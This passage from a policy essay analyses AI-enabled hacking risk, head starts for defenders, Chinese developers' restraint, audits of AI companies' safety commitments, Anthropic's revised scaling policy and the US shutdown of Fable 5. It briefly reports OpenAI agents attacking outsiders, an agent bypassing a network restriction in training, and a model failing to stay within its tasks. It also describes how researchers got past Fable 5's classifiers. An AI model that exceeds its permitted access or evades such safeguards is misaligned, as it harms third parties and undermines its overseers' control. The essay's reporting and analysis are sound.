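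| Head start | Slow repairs (τ = 12 months) | Fast repairs (τ = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 39% |
| 4 months | 28% | 49% |
| 7 months | 44% | 69% |
| 12 months | 63% | 86% |

The result depends only on the ratio of the head start, L, to the repair time, τ, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start. Developers have little control over when a rival publishes a similar model, but they can pay people to check reports and write patches. Repairs to open-source software may be slower than in either column, since maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, although many of the reports were recent.

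The head start also varies between defenders. Project Glasswing's first partners had four to five months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had less than three months, and those that first got access through Anthropic's expanded verification programme in October had none. Careful vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but the time it takes shortens the head start that restriction is supposed to give defenders.

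Real repairs differ from this curve. Defenders do not know about all the flaws on the first day, and newer models keep finding more. Defenders can also fix the most dangerous flaws first, so early repairs matter more than their share of the total. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If defenders fix 69% of 1,000 flaws, 310 remain, and the risk of a break-in may have fallen by much less than 69%.

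The calculation also treats a flaw as harmless once someone has written a fix, although the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

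Finally, a head start ends gradually, because attackers need time to learn how to use a new model. By then, defenders may have a better one. A developer that keeps releasing stronger models to defenders first can keep them a few months ahead, even though each model's advantage is temporary.

People disagree about whether disaster follows when the head start ends. Some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger, and he saw little public evidence that GLM-5.3 had caused such a change. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures then led people to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by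 his view but was nervous about it.

His argument doesn't account for the months defenders had spent fixing flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared. A fairly calm September therefore does not show what would have happened if the model had been released in April, when those flaws were still open. The calm does count against predictions that an open model of this kind would quickly cause a catastrophe whenever it arrived.

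### Restraint by Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so how long future head starts last depends heavily on Chinese developers. Several of them took steps in 2026 to limit the danger from their models.

In August, Z.AI gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This resembled Project Glasswing but was much shorter, because Z.AI published the model's weights before the end of the month. The partners had little time to fix anything before everyone else got a model whose safeguards were easy to remove.

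Moonshot changed the model itself, removing hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and trial-and-error exercises, The Indian Express reported. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are right, the measures lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still did better than its predecessor.

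Removing the training material is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Stripping out refusals restores an ability the model already had, but an ability it never learned has to be added by further training. A determined group with enough data and computing power could still do that. In Hacktron's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro failed at the first step of the exploit while GLM-5.3 got further, as expected if the filtering had worked. But a DeepSeek model failed at the same step, and Kimi K3 was already far behind the American models before Moonshot announced any filtering.

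Moonshot also said that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could meet this aim and still release a model far more dangerous than any earlier open-weight model, as long as the model fell short of the best closed ones. As closed models improve, Moonshot could publish stronger and stronger models.

In November, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, Ding and Anderson reported. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret because the company had also offered an earlier model, Qwen3-Max from September 2025, only through its own service, according to Edwards and Emberson's data. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can charge for every use, so it has a commercial reason to withhold the weights whether or not the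 model is dangerous.

It is also unclear how voluntary the Chinese companies' measures were. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI hacking tools in October. Moonshot announced its measures about a week later, and Tencent and Alibaba followed in November. The rules were still a draft and did not yet bind the companies, but a developer that expects an export ban on a product has good reason to change it in advance.

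The draft cannot explain all of these steps. Z.AI took its steps two months before the ministry published the draft. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data and trained one of the largest open-weight models in a week, so it must have decided earlier, although it may have known that rules were coming. If the threat of regulation was the main reason for the later steps, they may not last if Beijing drops or weakens its proposal. None of these companies can undo the release of GLM-5.3, which anyone with a copy can still use.

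## Whether developers have kept their promises

The Chinese companies' restraint is too recent to show whether it will last. American developers have made written promises about dangerous capabilities since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check whether the developers kept them.

### What the audits found

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

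The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreeing on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. The companies had promised to advance privacy, for instance, without saying what would count as an advance.

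The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored nothing, and none scored all three points. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it cannot be above 21% if only five companies scored and each got at most two of the three points.) Some companies may protect their weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief.

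Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that make neither got the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their tests covered all the dangers named in the commitments.

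The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent events. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the two audits.

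| Company | White House commitments shown by end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.AI | Did not sign | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

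None of the five companies with the lowest grades had signed the White House commitments. Four of them are Chinese or French, so the White House may never have asked them. Even so, good behaviour by the signatories offers limited protection if the least cautious developers have not signed.

The grades depend on the reviewers' opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several members of the panel have strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. But Wang and colleagues used a much more mechanical method and also ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta.

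Both audits measure what companies disclose better than what they do. A company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence gets no credit from Wang and colleagues, and one that publishes a good policy may not follow it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

This weakness soon became clear. The index named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment only days before the Hugging Face attack. It also gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but reviewers could not consider the company's April testing accident because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it. Such audits can also miss good conduct, since a company that does exactly what its safety framework requires may score as well as one that does more, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

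### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

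The deadline had some effect. Wildeford listed seven companies that had just published or updated their safety policies. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with published policies, one of which was a draft, but 01.AI and several other signatories had none. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but Mistral still lacked one in July 2026.

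Anyone can check whether a company published a document on time, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would hold back a model it could not make safe, because each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Outsiders can learn more from what happened when keeping such a promise seemed likely to hurt the company's business.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without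 adequate protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes no such general promise. Instead, an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. For now, the policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
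|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
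| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait if even one careless rival is close behind. The appendix also does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking, since the definition of "highly capable" currently depends on AI research.

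Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had been slow to act on safety. Some of the strictest protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

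Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, the company also cited "heightened competition".

This argument has some force, because a developer that holds back prevents less harm if its rivals go ahead. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it withdrew the promise before outsiders could see whether the company would keep it. Any competitor can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody has promised to stop first. The argument is also weaker for releasing models than for developing them, because a company that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales but can continue its research.

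People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The company had always said it would revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

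Voluntary promises seem to have worked when they were not too burdensome to keep. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build classifiers against biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new version did not lower any of the protections already in place. The new version also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, although Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments.

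Anthropic has also made two smaller changes, which may have been sensible but relaxed rules that it had to meet itself. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

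The policy has also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic issued four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0, then five between February and July 2026. Not all of the changes weakened it. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, the last of the five.

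### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

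These conditions are useful, especially the public announcement, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. When several companies' caution depends on their competitors' caution, one careless release can make them all less cautious. If a rival released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI's published policy would allow it to lower its requirements. Under Anthropic's published policy, the second commitment would not apply, because Anthropic could no longer count on every competitor being safe.

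Companies have backed away from other ethical promises. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that commitment in early 2025. Wildeford reports that the company cited competition and a complex geopolitical situation. He says that such a change may be justified, but that companies can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time and often face few consequences.

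### Restraint that cost something

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had planned a wide release for February 2026 but delayed it four months to build safeguards, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*. The dates fit the model's internal launch in February and the public release of Fable 5 in June, but Amodei's statement is the only evidence outsiders have of the original schedule.

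Anthropic could also have used OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April as a reason to end the delay sooner, but it waited another 47 days.

Several motives could explain this besides caution:

- Publicity. Anthropic could have got most of the attention from a delay of a few weeks, so publicity is a poor explanation for four months of lost sales.
- Limited computing capacity. A company without enough chips to serve everyone might prefer to call the shortage caution. This could have affected the timing in the spring. It does not explain the filters that Anthropic kept after June, which save little computing power because an older model answers many of the blocked requests.
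- Liability. Wildeford cites three legal researchers who think existing negligence law could cover a developer that fails to take reasonable precautions against misuse. Anthropic's own tests had shown what Mythos Preview could do, so it would have struggled to claim in court that it did not know of the danger.

Fear of liability is the hardest of these motives to distinguish from caution, because both would lead a company to build safeguards before release. The difference matters to potential victims only if the law changes, because a company that fears lawsuits may stop building safeguards when lawsuits become less likely.

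OpenAI paused training and shelved a release after its own agents had attacked outsiders. In August 2026, it put a two-week pause on the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got around a network restriction during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according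 to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Fear of liability is a much likelier motive for the pauses than publicity or a shortage of computing power, because a developer is the obvious defendant when its own agents break into another company. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, since businesses would hesitate to buy a model that ignores its instructions. Publicity is an unlikely motive because the pauses drew attention to OpenAI's failures. A shortage of computing power might lead a company to delay a release, but it would be a strange reason to stop training.

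In these cases, the harm to the developer itself (D in the inequality from the theory of promises) was large. They are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays when its own systems get out of control, but weaker evidence of how it will handle a model that does exactly what its customers want and is dangerous mainly to other people. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber were models of that kind, and OpenAI released both with restrictions.

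The pauses also went further than OpenAI's stated position. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they meant a coordinated pause by many companies in several countries on verifiable terms, and neither had said what would start or end it. OpenAI paused in August and September without requiring others to do the same, although its pauses were narrower and came after the damage.

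### Letting outsiders check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. Six months after making each commitment, companies could also report what they did about it and explain what they would not have done without it. This would make audits easier, but the companies would still write the reports.

Outside testing before release is more independent, but testers depend on developers for access, and the tests have other limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that results may not apply outside the settings in which researchers tested a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem gets worse when many AI agents work together. Testing a finished model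 also cannot reveal whether the company followed its own rules while developing it.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the procedures worked. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness. The other kind is a full review of a risk report, which version 3.0 of the policy requires only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version of the report omits important information. People within Anthropic's own governance decide whether both conditions are met. The rule became more important in November, when Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its threshold for AI research.

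On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to go further and place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea, and later that month six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator in a voluntary accord at the White House. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the terms:

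- METR's staff have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

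Researchers at METR who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

These terms are much better than those of ordinary testing, especially because they include the right to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could say. The new terms bring detection (q in the inequality) closer to the level a credible promise needs. METR still cannot stop a release, and no regulator or insurer has to act on its findings, whereas regulators and insurers did act on INPO's.

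Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Working full-time at Anthropic, the team's six members would provide about 300 person-weeks a year, more than INPO's inspectors spend on a nuclear site. About 20 inspectors spend five or six weeks on each site every two years, which comes to 50 to 60 person-weeks a year. But a nuclear plant changes slowly and INPO's inspectors know what to look for, while METR has to work out its methods as Anthropic builds new models.

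Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of the August risk report about chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Work by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic to survive, but it has a valuable relationship to lose. This conflict of interest would be smaller if all developers paid into a fund and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators.

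OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation before it starts, because evaluators working inside a company learn a lot from staff who are willing to talk.

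In November, after California sued it, OpenAI named four outside evaluators of its models, fulfilling part of what it had promised in September. To match Anthropic's arrangement with METR, OpenAI would also have to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

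## What happened when governments stepped in

Evaluators such as METR can publish what they find, but they cannot stop a release. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made federal review of new models voluntary.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Trump ruled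 out using this part of the order to require licensing or approval of new models.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to other trusted partners, so defenders may have to wait too, although news reports usually describe it as coming before public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

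That wait could use up part of the defenders' head start. Suppose a rival will publish a similar model in four and a half months, and defenders fix flaws at the faster of the two rates used earlier (τ = 6 months). With immediate access, they fix 53% of the flaws before the rival's release. A 30-day wait cuts this to 44%, and a 90-day wait to 22%. But a review doesn't delay defenders if it takes place while the developer is still running its own tests. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day review could have fitted within that period.

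The order also addressed the shortage of people to check and fix flaws. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It directed other agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary framework could have mandatory implications. The first compulsory step soon followed, although it came from a different law.

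### How Fable 5 went offline

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the launch of Fable 5 several times and that officials had not objected. A person quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

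On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Axios reported that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining what it was.

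Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

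The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality during use, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since Lutnick's rule excluded a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

### The disputed jailbreak

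Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

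Anthropic also explained why the safeguards had not fully blocked the technique. Fable's classifiers are meant to block harmful requests, such as asking the model for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking it to search for vulnerabilities. To make missing a dangerous request less likely, they also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and said Amazon had only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. But Anthropic describes searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, so Amazon may have got slightly further.

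Two outside experts supported Anthropic's view of the danger. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos was exaggerating, since Amazon and at least five other companies had been worried enough to call the government.

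The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described the workaround as opening up Mythos's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic and both experts disputed that description.

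In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

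On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's technique added little danger. But the government had to act on a report it had just received about a three-day-old model, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A short pause while both sides examined the report would have been easier to defend than an open-ended ban on foreigners.

There was no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

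- How much does it add to what an attacker can do with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions and might score high on the last two, because it involved fairly ordinary requests. Such a scale would help only if officials also agreed in advance on what score justifies a shutdown.

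### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter listed the organisations in an annex and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use the model. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

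Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes some sense if officials trusted the list of users more than the filters.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day and limited it to about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the government had requested the limited preview. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent officials the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback. OpenAI had judged that Sol was below its Critical threshold for hacking, so the government was asking for more restriction than the company's safety framework required.

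OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Park (2026) reported in *The Federal Gate* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

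Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

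- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own staff will help with the tests.
- It will report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

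Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often too, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defence. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models Anthropic had found able to identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus has its own safeguards, but the change may have reassured officials more than it hindered attackers.

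### Whether the government had the legal power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The method is quick because, as Kessler told Congress, it does not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. No interagency review took place in this case.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers what Commerce did. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but his restriction applied to all foreigners. He also cited a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That power seems to fit better, but Commerce still has to show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

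A Fable customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A rival might reproduce a model through distillation, but that seems a weak reason for Commerce to treat access to Fable as an export. Someone can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

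The administration had also weakened its own legal position in May 2025, when it cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but complied at once. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to negotiate with the government instead of waiting for a judge, so the government can use a legally doubtful power for weeks before any court rules on it.

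### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the June order. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Participation is still formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses now has to consider that it could receive a letter like Anthropic's.

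The threat could make voluntary schemes work better, as Wildeford's argument implies, because a shutdown is a much larger penalty (S) than bad publicity. But a penalty encourages companies to keep a promise only if they know what will trigger it. By its own account, Anthropic gave notice, allowed testing and received no objection, yet lost both models. A person familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Other developers could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials protect them better than good safeguards do.

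Partners may also become less willing to report problems if a report could lead the government to withdraw the product, while a competitor may have a reason to exaggerate them. There is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated, and as a major investor in Anthropic, it had reason not to.

Dean Ball, who previously advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. S&P Global reported that members of both parties in Congress were concerned. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

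The government can partly answer these criticisms. It acted about a day after hearing of a possible danger, a speed few formal procedures could match, and it reversed its decision in less than three weeks. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days. These delays were much shorter than the four months Anthropic says it postponed its own wide release.

The framework did little to clarify the rules. The administration finished it in early August and arranged to meet companies about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but decided not to publish it. It was still unavailable in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and said that Protect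 Democracy, an advocacy group, had criticized the secrecy.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's main use is to give the government early knowledge of new abilities, some of which it would want to keep private. That is a fair reason to keep the tests secret, but a weak one for hiding which models need review or how long a decision can take. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

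### Laws, drafts and the White House accord

Several other measures could do part of this work more openly. The table covers the main ones, including the two American measures already described.

| Measure | Status | Can it require testing? | Can it block a release? | Can it decide who gets access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general AI models since August 2026 | Yes | Not by requiring approval in advance, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Not directly |
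| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Only tests that a developer's own framework includes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mainly through the developer's own framework | No | No |
| US export controls | In force, but their reach over hosted models is disputed | Not formally, though officials can make it part of a deal | Yes, in practice | Yes |
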